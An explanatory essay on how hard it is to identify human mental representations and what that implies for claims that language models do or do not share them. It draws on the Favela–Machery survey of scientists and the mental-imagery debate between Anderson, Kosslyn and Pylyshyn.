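# How hard human mental representations are to identify, and what that means for judging machine representations

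## What a mental representation is, and four ways two systems could share one

A mental representation is an internal state that stands for something and that a person, animal or machine uses as standing for it. Cognitive scientists posit such states to explain behaviour. For example, a person who sees a cab coming can step out of its way or hail it, although the cab is in the street and whatever guides the decision is in the person's head. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) gives the popular explanation that the person is in a state that is about the cab, and the brain works out what to do by operating on that state. Some researchers doubt that such states are needed as often as their colleagues suppose. They point out that a fielder can catch a ball by running so that it seems to move at a constant speed, without calculating where it will land.

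Researchers now ask whether artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have representations too, and whether these resemble ours. In the Mindscape podcast episode *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada argues that large language models (LLMs), which are networks trained on text, think more like humans than we suppose. Klein (2025) takes the opposite view in *What Do Language Models Model?*. He argues that human language relies on "supralinear" formats, roughly those with more structure than a plain sequence, while the transformer, the standard design for language models, supports linear formats at best. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call such disputes starkly polarised and see no agreed way to settle them.

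Both claims depend on a description of people as well as machines. If human language does not use the formats that Klein attributes to it, his contrast fails, even if his account of transformers is accurate. The description of people is far from secure. Sprevak and Fallon observe in *Intro to the Symposium* that psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers do not even agree on what the word "representation" means.

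### One route in two formats

In a field experiment in Tübingen, Germany, for example, Meilinger and Knauff (2008), in *Ask for directions or use a map*, prepared two sheets of paper for the same 320-metre walk through the city centre. One had a map that a geographer drew to scale, with no landmarks or street names. The other had written directions: straight on, right at the second intersection, right again at the second intersection, then left, and so on to the goal.

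The *content* of a representation is what it is about, which for both sheets is the route. The *vehicle* is the physical state that carries the content, here the ink marks. A vehicle's physical properties matter only if its user is sensitive to them. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, note that the printed shapes and colours on a map matter but the type of paper does not. In a brain, neurons' firing rate probably matters, and their colour or smell does not.

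The *format* is how the vehicle encodes the content. The map spreads the route over two dimensions, whereas the directions give it as a series of instructions. This difference has practical consequences, which Simon makes precise in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*. Two representations are "informationally equivalent" if we can construct each from the other without loss. They are "computationally equivalent" if we can also draw the same inferences from each with about the same amount of work. Simon's example is a rectangle twice as long as it is high, with one line that cuts it into two squares and another that runs between opposite corners. To find out whether the lines cross inside the rectangle, someone who has only sentences about the figure must prove a theorem, someone who has the coordinates of the points must solve a pair of equations, and someone who has a drawing can just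 look. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, argue more generally that diagrams typically display information that sentences leave implicit, and that readers of the sentences must compute it, sometimes with a lot of work.

Meilinger and Knauff call their two sheets informationally equivalent. The sheets don't quite meet Simon's definition, because nobody could redraw a scale map, with its distances and exact angles, from a list of left and right turns. They have the same content about which way to turn, but not about how far to walk. Any claim that two systems represent "the same thing" therefore depends on how finely we describe that thing.

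Lastly, *functional use* is the part a state plays in producing later processing and behaviour. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a map of Toronto whose owner can only use it to soak up spilled milk. The map still shows the streets, but they make no difference to anything the owner does. Use also makes error possible. A traveller who relies on an outdated map will try to turn onto a street that no longer exists, and a walker who mistakes a dog for a wolf will run from it. Both are cases of *misrepresentation*, in which a state represents something as so when it is not. Martínez lists this among the things any theory of representation must allow for.

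### Unconscious states, and the problem of describing them

Most of the states that cognitive science posits differ from the conscious thoughts and beliefs that people ordinarily describe as being "in mind". Yetman's model cases are the cognitive map, the feature detector and the parse tree. A cognitive map is a set of brain states that tracks where things are. A feature detector is a cell or group of cells that responds to something specific, such as an edge at a certain angle. A parse tree is the grammatical structure that a listener assigns to a sentence. People have no direct awareness of any of these, so a network could have something like a cognitive map without having beliefs, let alone consciousness. Yetman argues that LLMs do have representations, but leaves open whether these amount to beliefs or understanding.

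Finding such a state does not settle how to describe it. Martínez distinguishes the question of what makes something a representation at all (a neuron's colour, for example, is not one) from the question of what a given representation is about. With place cells, neuroscientists can record from the vehicle, but its content and format remain in dispute. These cells, found in the hippocampus, fire when an animal occupies a particular spot. Many researchers take them to represent places and to form part of a cognitive map. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani accept that the cells represent but dispute much of this description. Neighbouring cells do not stand for neighbouring spots, as neighbouring marks on a map would. The relation that matters is how likely cells are to fire together, which is higher for cells representing nearby spots. There is also evidence that the same system handles "distances"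 between abstract concepts, so place cells may not always, or even often, be about places.

In other cases they have much less evidence. Female baboons track a social hierarchy in which families outrank families and, within a family, younger mature sisters outrank older ones. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss a proposal by the philosopher Elisabeth Camp that baboons represent this hierarchy in something like a tree diagram. If one baboon moves in the tree, all her relations to the others change at once, whereas a list of sentences ("X outranks Y", "X outranks Z") would need correcting line by line. The proposal is plausible, but it is inferred from what baboons can and cannot do, and nobody has observed the tree itself.

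Sprevak and Fallon warn against applying assumptions about maps and sentences on paper to the insides of brains and AI systems. A paper map has a reader who knows what maps are for, but inside a brain or an AI system the only "reader" is another mechanism. Martínez similarly notes that an onlooker can read a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree does. The Tübingen sheets help distinguish the four terms, but it would be a mistake to expect a little map or list in anyone's head.

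### Layers and activations

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called a weight. A unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function f to the total, which gives a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). The result, a, is the unit's *activation*. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, an *activation vector*, which the next layer takes as its input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors on some task. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or part of a word in a text, then train it further on sample conversations and on people's preferences between answers.

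After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the activations change with every input, and either could be a vehicle. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that networks probably have several kinds of vehicle and several formats, much as a language has both names and sentences. Some of these formats may not resemble any written notation. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* cites work in which networks come close to combining ideas systematically using many "soft constraints", without explicit symbols or rules.

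Researchers who study the insides of networks usually speak of "features", a word that can be confusing. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that it sometimes refers to a vehicle, such as a unit that responds to dogs' snouts, and sometimes to the content, which in this case is the snouts themselves.

We can also measure the distance between activation vectors. Suppose a layer of three units produces the activations (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) for a picture of a dog, (0.8, 0.9, 0.1) for a wolf and (0.1, 0.0, 0.9) for a teapot. The straight-line distance between dog and wolf is about 0.14, and the teapot is about 1.39 from either. This pattern of distances is the layer's *representational geometry*. A brain region with millions of neurons could show the same pattern, which is why geometry appeals to researchers who want to compare systems whose parts do not correspond one to one.

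### Four senses of "the same representation"

Saying that a person and a network share a representation could mean at least four things. The two might represent the same thing (same content) or encode it in the same way (same format). The relative distances between responses to a set of items might be the same in both systems (same geometry). Or the states might play the same role in later processing and behaviour (same functional use). The physical vehicles that carry the representations plainly differ, since one system uses neurons and the other uses computer chips.

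Two systems can share a representation in any one of these four ways without sharing it in the others. The map of Tübingen and the directions have the same content about the turns, but in different formats. A map of Toronto has the same format as the Tübingen map but different content.

A map's geometry is the pattern of distances between the marks on the paper, and people distort it freely when they sketch. In *Pictorial and Verbal Tools for Conveying Routes*, Tversky and Lee (1999) collected sketch maps from passers-by near a university campus, who drew intersections at roughly 90 degrees whatever the real angle. In a later test, they encouraged 14 students to mark irregular intersections accurately, but only 43% marked any of them as something other than a right angle. Such a sketch has the same content and broad format as a surveyor's map of the same route, but a different geometry. A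 list of coordinates for every corner preserves the geometry of the surveyor's map but changes the format, since it is no longer a picture. If two towns happened to have identical street grids, their maps would have the same geometry but different content, because they would be about different places.

The way a system uses a representation can also vary independently of the representation's content, format and geometry. Yetman's traveller in Toronto could line up the map's compass rose exactly opposite to a real compass and go wrong at every turn, even though the map itself hasn't changed. Mallory applies the same reasoning to networks. He argues that distances between activations represent relations between things only if the network performs some operation that uses those distances. Transformers have such operations, in components called attention heads, but recurrent networks, an older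 design, do not. Two systems could therefore have identical geometry when only one of them uses it.

Different formats on paper can serve the same use. Meilinger and Knauff gave twelve people a few minutes to study a map of one route and directions for another, then had them walk both from memory. The walks took 5.3 minutes on average after studying a map and 4.9 after studying directions, and people got lost about once either way. With twelve participants, this is weak evidence that the two work equally well. The researchers concede that differences of that size would have needed more than ten times as many participants to reach statistical significance. In a questionnaire, all twelve reported that they had turned the map into directions while memorising it. They also made fewer errors when they later described the routes in words (7) than when they drew them (17). Meilinger and Knauff conclude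 that people remembered the route in a language-based format whichever they had studied. If so, the map and the directions were already in the same format in memory when people started walking. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on self-report and error counts, because nobody could inspect the memories.

A comparison between people and machines can thus be right in one sense and wrong in another. Klein's denial is about format. According to Sprevak and Fallon, he allows that LLMs can represent complex structures in language and in the world, so someone who thinks these systems have human-like *content* need not disagree with him.

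### What might follow from uncertainty about people

People who accept that human representations are hard to identify can draw very different conclusions about machines.

Our ignorance about human mental representations weakens some particular claims that machines lack them. Critics often judge networks against a description of human thought that no one has confirmed in humans. If we cannot show that people have a given format, its absence from a network does not prove that the two differ. It is harder to defend a general rule that nobody is entitled to deny machines the human kind of representation, because the same ignorance undermines the claim that machines are like us. A denial may even need less support than an assertion, just as a single street missing from one of two maps shows that they differ, while showing that they are the same requires checking every street.

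Another conclusion is that we can't say whether human and machine representations are the same, because we can't compare something with an unknown. This is more even-handed, but it follows only if we are uncertain about every property we might want to compare. We seem to be able to learn some facts about human memory without fully understanding its format. Simon describes an experiment in which bilingual people read sentences, half in English and half in French, and afterwards often said they had already seen a sentence that they had seen only in translation. They had often retained the meaning of a sentence but not its wording.

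This suggests that researchers can still compare particular properties of representations. Simon thought it impossible to describe representations in a wholly neutral language, because a language is itself a form of representation, so he proposed asking in which respects two representations are equivalent. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly compares the difficulty of understanding current systems to the old difficulty of understanding the human mind, and recommends the methods that cognitive scientists developed for studying the mind. Comparing a property this way requires a test that applies to both people and networks and would give a different result if the property were missing. Simon also remarked that it is much easier to find out what is going on inside a computer than inside a brain, so the property will probably be harder to establish in people than in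 networks.

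## What surveyed researchers count as a representation

To test whether a person and a network share a representation, researchers need some idea of what counts as one. Philosophers have mostly worked this out by reflection and from hand-picked examples. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, instead surveyed neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. They preregistered the survey, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses with a public registry in advance.

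Favela and Machery sent 14,338 recruitment emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. The survey was finished by 736 people. They excluded anyone below graduate-student level, anyone who could not say what the survey had been about, and anyone who gave the same number throughout. They also excluded the few people who called themselves cognitive scientists, a departure from their plan. The statistics they report correspond to about 520 people, fewer than the 736 who finished.

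### Four stories about a brain response

Participants read about an invented experiment in which someone looks at alternating pictures, for example of faces and houses, while equipment records activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region known for its role in recognising faces. They then read six descriptions of that activity: it represents the stimuli, is about them, identifies them, carries information about them, responds to them, or processes them. They rated each description from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"), with 4 as neutral.

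Favela and Machery class "represents", "is about" and "identifies" as intentional descriptions, which imply that the activity stands for something. They class "responds to" and "processes" as causal descriptions, which don't imply this. "Carries information" could have belonged to either group, and they included it partly to see which one it would resemble. They borrowed the method from linguists, who often learn more about a word by getting people to use it than by asking them to define it.

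Each participant completed four studies in random order, each on a question that a precise concept of representation might be expected to settle. In the study of scale, some participants read about a single neuron and others about the whole brain area. In the study of specificity, the area responded either only to faces or to both faces and houses. In the study of function, some participants learned only that the area's activity correlated with faces, while others also learned the area's place in a wider network for recognising them. In the study of error, everyone read about an area that normally responds to faces but had once responded to a house.

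The table gives effect sizes as η², the share of all the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for.

| What differed between the stories | Effect of that difference | Effect of which description people rated |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron or a whole area | 0.001 or less | 0.20 |
| Response to faces only, or to faces and houses | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Correlation only, or a place in a wider network | 0.002 | 0.19 |
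| Nothing (everyone read about the stray response) | none to measure | 0.02 |

In the first three rows, the wording affected answers far more than the facts of the story did. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted that the activity responded to the stimuli, processed them and carried information about them, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it *represented* them. Individual answers to that question clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps. The participants' discipline never accounted for more than 2% of the variation.

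Specificity was the only feature that clearly affected the use of "represents", and only among psychologists. They were slightly more willing to use the word when the area responded to faces alone, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Among neuroscientists the difference was about 0.1, too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. Learning that the area belonged to a wider network had no detectable effect on either group's willingness to use the word.

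In the study of error, neuroscientists and psychologists on average disagreed that the brain had misrepresented the house. This surprised Favela and Machery, who had predicted that scientists would be willing to say it had. Philosophers were less reluctant to say so. Most philosophers hold that anything that can represent can also misrepresent. Smoke is only a "natural sign" of fire because it carries information about the fire but can't misrepresent it. Favela and Machery conclude that scientists' concept of representation may be too imprecise to separate representations from natural signs.

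When the survey asked "Does cognition involve representations?", a very large majority in all three disciplines said yes. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, finds it odd to call this consensus "mainstream representationalism" when nobody is sure what it commits people to. Favela and Machery answer in *Reply to Ben Baker* that this was part of their point, since scientists agree that representations are important without really knowing what the word means.

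### Does hesitation show that the concept is defective?

A researcher may give a neutral answer because they have no clear idea of what a representation is, or because they have a clear idea and think the story leaves out the fact they need to decide. For example, a psychologist might call brain activity a representation only if later processes use it to recognise the face, and a graph of the activity doesn't show whether they do.

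The study of function partly answers this objection, because participants who learned about the wider network were no more willing to say "represents". But belonging to a network is weak evidence that the brain uses the area's activity. If an experimenter changed that activity and people then failed to recognise faces, that would be much better evidence. The survey doesn't show how participants would have described that case.

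Favela and Machery can also point out that the same people, reading the same stories, accepted the causal descriptions. If the stories had been too short, we might expect people to hesitate about those too. However, the graph shows that the area responds to faces, but not that it represents them. We would expect this contrast if the concept of representation were vague, but also if it were demanding.

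The results on error are even harder to interpret. In a discussion of Favela and Machery's *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, a reader suggested that scientists might want to know much more about what a brain area does before saying it had made a mistake. Machery conceded that the data could not rule this out. His only evidence against it was that the area's role in face processing is well known, so a response to a house looks like a failure. But a single stray response could also be noise, which a careful scientist would hesitate to call a misrepresentation.

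Scientists may also become more cautious when philosophers ask the questions, if they know that philosophers are particular about the word "representation", as Richmond (2023) notes in a commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*.

The large majority for "yes" is also less informative than it looks, because respondents who give the same answer may disagree about something fundamental. Inman Harvey, a long-standing critic of the concept, remarked in the same online discussion that one respondent may say yes because he thinks representations explain cognition, and another because he thinks they are among the things a theory of cognition must explain.

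The survey does support the narrower conclusion that a selective response to a stimulus is not enough, by itself, to make most of these scientists confident that the brain represents that stimulus. It is unclear what would be enough. All the stories concerned pictures and a face-responsive area, so we can't infer how the same people would describe a memory, a word's meaning or a cognitive map. The sample was also too small to compare subfields, such as molecular and systems neuroscience. And opinions about a word are poor evidence about the brain, so neither scientists' unanimous agreement nor their inability to define the term would settle whether people have mental representations.

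### Reform, elimination or tolerance

Favela and Machery think disputes about the human mind can go on indefinitely when the concept of representation is imprecise. For instance, when people retrieve and use concepts, brain scans sometimes show activity in areas that control movement or perception. Some cognitive neuroscientists count this activity as part of how the brain represents the concepts, while critics call it incidental. Favela and Machery argue that the two sides are unlikely to settle this without a more precise account of what makes brain activity a representation.

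In 2023 they considered two remedies without choosing between them. Researchers could reform the concept by specifying how a representation must depend on what it represents and how the brain must use it. Pohl and colleagues' framework for testing neural representations is one attempt to set such standards. Researchers could instead abandon the concept and describe the brain in the causal and informational terms that participants already accepted.

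By the time of the precis, Favela and Machery doubted that redefining "representation" or abandoning it would work, because philosophers' definitions have little influence on neuroscientists and the word is too widespread to remove. They suggested accepting the imprecision instead. Biologists have long used "gene" in several senses, and the looseness may help those who study molecules talk to those who study behaviour.

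This option became more important in *The concept of representation in the brain sciences*, their 2025 follow-up in *Mind & Language*. In *Where did real representations go*, the neuroscientist John Krakauer describes them as proposing that the term probably refers to nothing real, so scientists should tolerate and even encourage imprecision because it promotes comparisons between fields. He calls this "a sad fate" for such an important concept. In Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, a podcast discussion of the exchange, Machery presents the idea more tentatively, as a "gambit" that historians and philosophers of science would still have to investigate. Favela says in the same discussion that he would prefer to get rid of the word.

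Krakauer thinks mental representations are real, and says anyone who doubts this should spend a week on a neurology ward, where they can see disease take those representations away. He objects to neuroscientists using the same word for a mere correlation between brain activity and the outside world. He says researchers studying the stretch reflex rarely say that the sensors in a muscle "represent" its position, but researchers do call the same sort of correlation a representation when they find it in the prefrontal cortex during a more cognitive task. Machery accepted this as a plausible prediction that someone could test by analysing published texts. Rosa Cao, a philosopher who trained as a neuroscientist, would let each subfield keep its own usage as long as nobody switches between senses and then claims to have explained the mind.

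Richmond defends imprecision on different grounds. On his account, Favela and Machery show that "representation" doesn't sort brain activity neatly into two classes, but scientists use concepts for more than sorting. Researchers who study misinformation borrow models from the study of viruses, and engineers model traffic with the equations of fluid flow, without believing that a rumour is a virus or that traffic is a fluid. If we asked them to rate the statement "the traffic is a fluid", we would learn almost nothing about why the concept is useful to them.

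*Experimental philosophy of science*, a 2026 paper that develops the same objection, proposes a better experiment, modelled on a study by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. She described a toy system to one group by its mechanism and to another by its function, and the two groups then judged causes differently. Researchers could similarly prompt scientists to think of a system as representing something, or not, and measure how well they then predict or explain the system's behaviour. This would show what the concept of representation contributes to scientific work, which Favela and Machery's ratings cannot.

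Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that some ambiguity is unavoidable for now. Neuroscientists use the concept to explain how the brain produces capacities such as memory and perception, but they don't yet know what a successful explanation will look like. It might refer to single neurons, to networks or to patterns that unfold over time. The capacities, such as "working memory", can also be interpreted in several ways. A strict definition of representation could therefore rule out the correct explanation before anyone finds it.

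Their example is the retina. Its cells respond to both light and pressure, which is why people see flashes when they press on their closed eyes. Scientists say that the cells represent light and not pressure, because only the response to light is relevant to vision, the capacity they want to explain. The choice therefore depends partly on the question scientists are asking. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa still reject talk of representation that serves only a researcher's career. A reader of their post asked how scientists would recognise success if they can't yet say what they are looking for, and argued that no number of correlations could establish what brain activity is *about*. The first objection seems too strong, since scientists often refine a question while answering it, but the second describes a real gap between the recordings and the conclusions people draw from them.

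These defences work better for research within neuroscience than for comparisons between people and machines. Models of epidemics can improve the study of misinformation even though misinformation is not a virus. Similarly, a researcher may learn a lot by treating a network's activations as representations without having shown that they are representations. But someone who claims that a network has or lacks the kind of representation people have is sorting cases, and needs a criterion for doing so.

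### One word for two claims

Favela and Machery's results don't show how AI researchers use the word "representation". They had planned a broader sample but excluded computer scientists during recruitment. Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the usage in AI is fundamentally different. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary of their argument, the AI concept differs from both the cognitive science concept and the models that scientists build in semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and use. Sprevak and Fallon say people commonly assume that the representations in modern AI are of the same kind as one or the other.

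Cao says in Middlebrooks that, in the tradition that comes from computer science, anything that carries information about a stimulus can be a representation, whether or not a later process uses it. She says people apply the word to any activation in a deep neural network.

In this loose sense, every activation vector in a network that labels photographs as "dog" or "wolf" is a representation, even if nobody has worked out what the vector is about or the later layers ignore it. If the network labels a dog as a wolf, the label is wrong, but calling the vector a representation doesn't imply that the vector is wrong. By contrast, when a walker mistakes a dog for a wolf and runs, cognitive scientists would say that the walker runs because of a state that wrongly stands for a wolf.

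The sentence "people and networks both represent wolves" can therefore make a strong claim about people and a weak one about networks. Evidence that the network's activations differ between dogs and wolves supports only the weak claim. The strong claim requires a state that stands for wolves, can be wrong about them, and guides what the network does next. The network may well have such a state, but showing that takes further evidence. A critic can make the opposite mistake by finding that some activation has no effect on the output and concluding that the network has no representations in the stronger sense.

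*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) also supports the contrast with scientific models. It argues that ordinary deep networks don't readily qualify as scientific representations, because the people who build and use them typically skip the interpretation that connects a model to its target. A physicist who models a planet as a point decides what the point stands for, but nobody assigns a meaning to each unit of a typical network.

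The line between AI and the study of the mind is less sharp than this suggests, however. Some neuroscientists may be closer to AI researchers than to philosophers of mind in what they count as a representation. Poldrack's *The physics of representation* (2020) relates neuroscientists' concept of representation to the one in machine learning, and Cao observes that systems neuroscientists often use the word for whatever pattern of activity they have recorded. The neuroscientists in Favela and Machery's survey were unwilling to speak of misrepresentation and gave no sign that activity needs a function to count as a representation. Error and use are two of the three respects in which Poth and Schuster set AI apart. A comparison of brain recordings with network activations could therefore use the word consistently, in the loose sense for both, and still leave open whether either system has a *mental*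 representation.

One remedy is to use different words. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes a "relational" sense of representation, familiar from debates about scientific models, from a "functional" sense, which it mostly calls "learned transformation" instead. This substitution helps check claims about machines. "The network has a learned transformation of pictures of wolves" is true of almost any image classifier, and few people would take it to mean that the network thinks of wolves as we do.

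## Why behaviour alone does not fix the form of a representation

To find out which representations people have, psychologists have mostly studied behaviour. They give people a task and record their answers, errors and response times. The best-known argument over how much such records can reveal is about mental images. People asked whether a horse's knees or the tip of its tail is higher off the ground often say they had to picture the horse. Psychologists disagree about whether the mental state behind the answer has the format of a picture or something closer to a set of sentences.

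### The dispute over mental images

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* points out that "mental imagery" can refer to an experience that resembles seeing, to picture-like representations that might cause it, or to whatever representations do cause it. The dispute is about what causes the experience, and people who doubt that there are inner pictures don't usually deny that people have it.

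Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) defended a picture-like format. They compared a mental image to a temporary display that a computer generates on a screen from more abstract stored data. Each part of such a display stands for a part of the object, so the rear of an image of a car represents the rear of the car. Sentences don't work this way, since the word "my" in "my car" doesn't stand for any part of the car.

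Their opponents thought that people store visual information as *propositions*. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) lists three features of a proposition: it is more abstract than any sentence that expresses it, it can be true or false, and it is built by explicit rules. A proposition is therefore structured like a sentence but need not be in English or any other spoken language.

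Much of the evidence for mental pictures came from reaction times. In one experiment that Kosslyn and colleagues describe, people learned to draw a map of an imaginary island with seven objects on it. They then pictured the map, focused on one object and scanned to another. People took longer when the two objects were farther apart on the map. When a second group had to decide whether an object was on the map, without having to consult the image, distance made no difference to how long they took.

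Someone who believes that mental images consist of propositions can explain longer scanning times by supposing that people move through a network of linked facts, with more links between things that are further apart. Kosslyn and colleagues tried to rule this out by varying the distance and the number of intervening items separately, and found that each added to the time. Zenon Pylyshyn, a persistent critic of inner pictures, argues instead in *Mental imagery* (2002) that people who are told to imagine something simulate what they believe would happen if they saw it. They know that it takes longer to look across a larger distance, so they take longer to imagine doing so.

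Pylyshyn illustrates this with a box that emits long and short pulses in a regular pattern. The pulses are English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", not from the box's wiring. The same box would produce a different pattern if it transmitted a different language. Similarly, scanning times might reflect what people know about the world rather than the format of their images.

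There is some evidence that beliefs can affect scanning times. Kosslyn and colleagues discuss an experiment in which two roads on a map were equally long, but one had a sign reading "80 miles" and the other "20 miles". People took longer to scan the road marked 80 miles. Kosslyn and colleagues reply that this shows only that beliefs *can* change scanning times, not that they cause the ordinary effect of distance. They also found that the effect was no stronger in participants who had guessed that distance and time mattered, or who admitted to adjusting their responses, than in everyone else. This is a good reply to the charge that people were deliberately trying to please the experimenters. It is less effective against Pylyshyn, because people may use knowledge that they can't report using.

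### How one code can mimic another

Anderson argued that experiments of this kind could never decide between the two formats. Any prediction about behaviour depends on both a representation and the processes that operate on it, so a theorist can compensate for a different representation by changing the processes. He gave a general method for doing this.

Suppose a person sees a stimulus S, such as a letter on a screen. An encoding process E turns it into an internal state, a transformation T changes that state, and a decision process D turns the result into a response. The response is D(T(E(S))).

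Take a second code, and let f be a function that translates each state of the first code into its own state of the second. Its inverse, f⁻¹, translates back. We write f∘E for "do E, then f", and can build the second system's processes as follows.

1. Set E* = f∘E. When the second system encounters S, it enters the state f(E(S)), which is the translation of the first system's state.
2. Set T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹. This translates the state back into the first code, applies T, and translates the result into the second code. The new state is f(T(E(S))).
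3. Set D* = D∘f⁻¹. This translates back once more and applies the original decision process, which gives D(T(E(S))).

The second system gives the same response as the first to every stimulus. This holds even if the transformation runs many times, because each f⁻¹ cancels the f at the end of the previous step. The two systems pass through the same number of steps, and each state of one corresponds to a state of the other. If corresponding steps also take the same time, the reaction times match too.

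That last condition is demanding because T*, taken literally, involves three operations where the first system needs one, so the second system has to perform them faster. Anderson accepted this and replied that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule out the extra speed.

The two codes must also preserve the same distinctions. If the second code records which letter appeared but not whether it was mirror-reversed, f maps two different states to the same one, and no process can then recover the difference. Behaviour can therefore rule out some codes. If people can reliably tell a letter from its mirror image, some state inside them must preserve that distinction.

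### Rotating a letter

Anderson applied the recipe to an experiment in which the psychologists Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or mirror-reversed. People generally took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning an image of it at a steady speed.

In Anderson's picture-like model, a grid of ones and zeros records which squares the letter fills. The system rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid of the normal letter. It answers "normal" if the two are close enough and "reversed" otherwise.

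In his propositional model, the letter R is a list of facts about six strokes. These facts include each stroke's length and shape, the angles between strokes, and the direction of each important point from the centre of the upright. The top of the upright is at 90 degrees, its foot is at 270, and the tip of the slanting leg is at 315.

Rotation changes only the directions of the points in this list, so the system doesn't have to convert the list into a grid, rotate the grid and convert it back, as the recipe for T* literally requires. To turn the letter by 10 degrees, it can change 90 to 100, 270 to 280 and 315 to 325, and leave the lengths and the angles between strokes alone. In either model, a letter tilted by 120 degrees needs twelve such steps and one tilted by 60 degrees needs six. If each step takes the same time in both models, they predict the same reaction times.

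This example matters more than the proof because it shows that one model can mimic another without being contrived. Anderson thought his propositional model was, if anything, the more plausible of the two.

### Replies about translation, timing and simplicity

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He alleged several fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. This assumption can fail when one representation records details that the other omits. For example, a grid can record that one stroke of the R is thick and another is smudged, but those details are missing from a list of six clean strokes. To make the translation work in general, we would have to keep adding facts to the list. A list that states whether each square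 is filled would always be enough, but it would be a proposition-like code only in a weak sense. Real theories of imagery usually differ in what they omit as well as in how they encode the rest, and experiments can detect such omissions.

Pylyshyn agreed with Anderson that the case for inner pictures was weak, but rejected his argument in a reply published in 1979. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, later distinguished two ways in which theories can be equivalent. They are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do so by the same internal steps. Suppose two theories both predict reaction times correctly, but one calculates the times from an equation, while in the other they follow from the number of operations performed. Pylyshyn says that psychologists would prefer the second because it explains the times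 rather than merely reproducing them.

Anderson's two models of rotation are harder to separate in this way, since both derive the times from a number of steps. Kosslyn and colleagues therefore asked why each model should take those steps. They dismissed the formal proof as uninteresting, because anyone can make a theory more complicated by adding an operation and its inverse. They concentrated instead on the letters. They argued that a grid cannot represent shape separately from orientation, so a system that uses one has to turn a tilted letter upright before it can compare shapes. A list of propositions can state the orientation separately, which lets the system compare shapes without changing it. Even if the orientation has to change, a list gives no reason to change it gradually.

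The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because a letter and its mirror image differ in Anderson's list only in the directions of the points, so the system does have to correct for the tilt before it can tell them apart. The second half is stronger, since a system that stores a direction as a number could subtract 120 degrees at once. Anderson would reply that small, slow changes to a number are no more arbitrary than small, slow rotations of a grid. A computer can also rotate a grid in one calculation. Kosslyn and colleagues say that small steps keep the rotation accurate, but this reason for gradual rotation depends on how their particular mechanism works.

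They also made the new prediction that a larger image should take longer to rotate, and that the extra time should increase with the angle. This follows from their model, in which rotation means going through a region of the grid and moving its contents. Preliminary data seemed to support the prediction. Anderson's list of strokes gives no reason to expect such an effect, although he could add an assumption that produces it. By his own account, the successful prediction would support Kosslyn's representation and processes together, but not the representation alone.

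Anderson thought that some theories could be better than others that made the same predictions. He accepted that there would be a reason to reject an imitation of a process if the simplest way to produce it really were to translate, apply the original process and translate back. He also thought that research might show whether people have one code for everything or separate codes for words and pictures. A single code would be simpler, since one set of laws could cover both kinds of information, but he favoured separate codes because they would be more efficient. Programmers had added arrays and character strings to the language LISP because its original lists were inefficient for some tasks, and he expected evolution to have favoured specialised codes for similar reasons. But he doubted that arguments from simplicity or efficiency would reveal what *format* the codes had.

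Simplicity may be an unreliable guide even to the number of codes. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* cites an experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg in which people saw a short list of digits and then said whether a particular digit had been on it. The time they took depended on the length of the list but not on the digit's position, which suggests that they went through the whole list even after finding a match. If the brain uses an inefficient procedure for something so basic, the most economical theory of a mental process may be false.

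Anderson also conceded that if scientists opened the brain and found a grid of activity corresponding to a picture of an object, it would be unreasonable to keep doubting that the brain contained such a grid. The physiological evidence of his day was much less direct. For instance, it suggested that the right half of the brain was better at spatial tasks, but that could be because it held the procedures for those tasks rather than pictures. In 2002, Pylyshyn argued that newer evidence from brain imaging still did not show that mental images were picture-like. He defended the starting assumption that they have the same format as other thoughts and differ only in being about how things look, though he admitted that "in my heart of hearts" he did not believe it.

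### What remains of the argument

Anderson showed that behaviour tests a representation and a process together, and none of his critics refuted that. Behaviour can still reveal which distinctions a code preserves and eliminate many combinations of code and process. Anderson remarked that no existing model accounted for all the known results about imagery, so finding even one that did would be an achievement.

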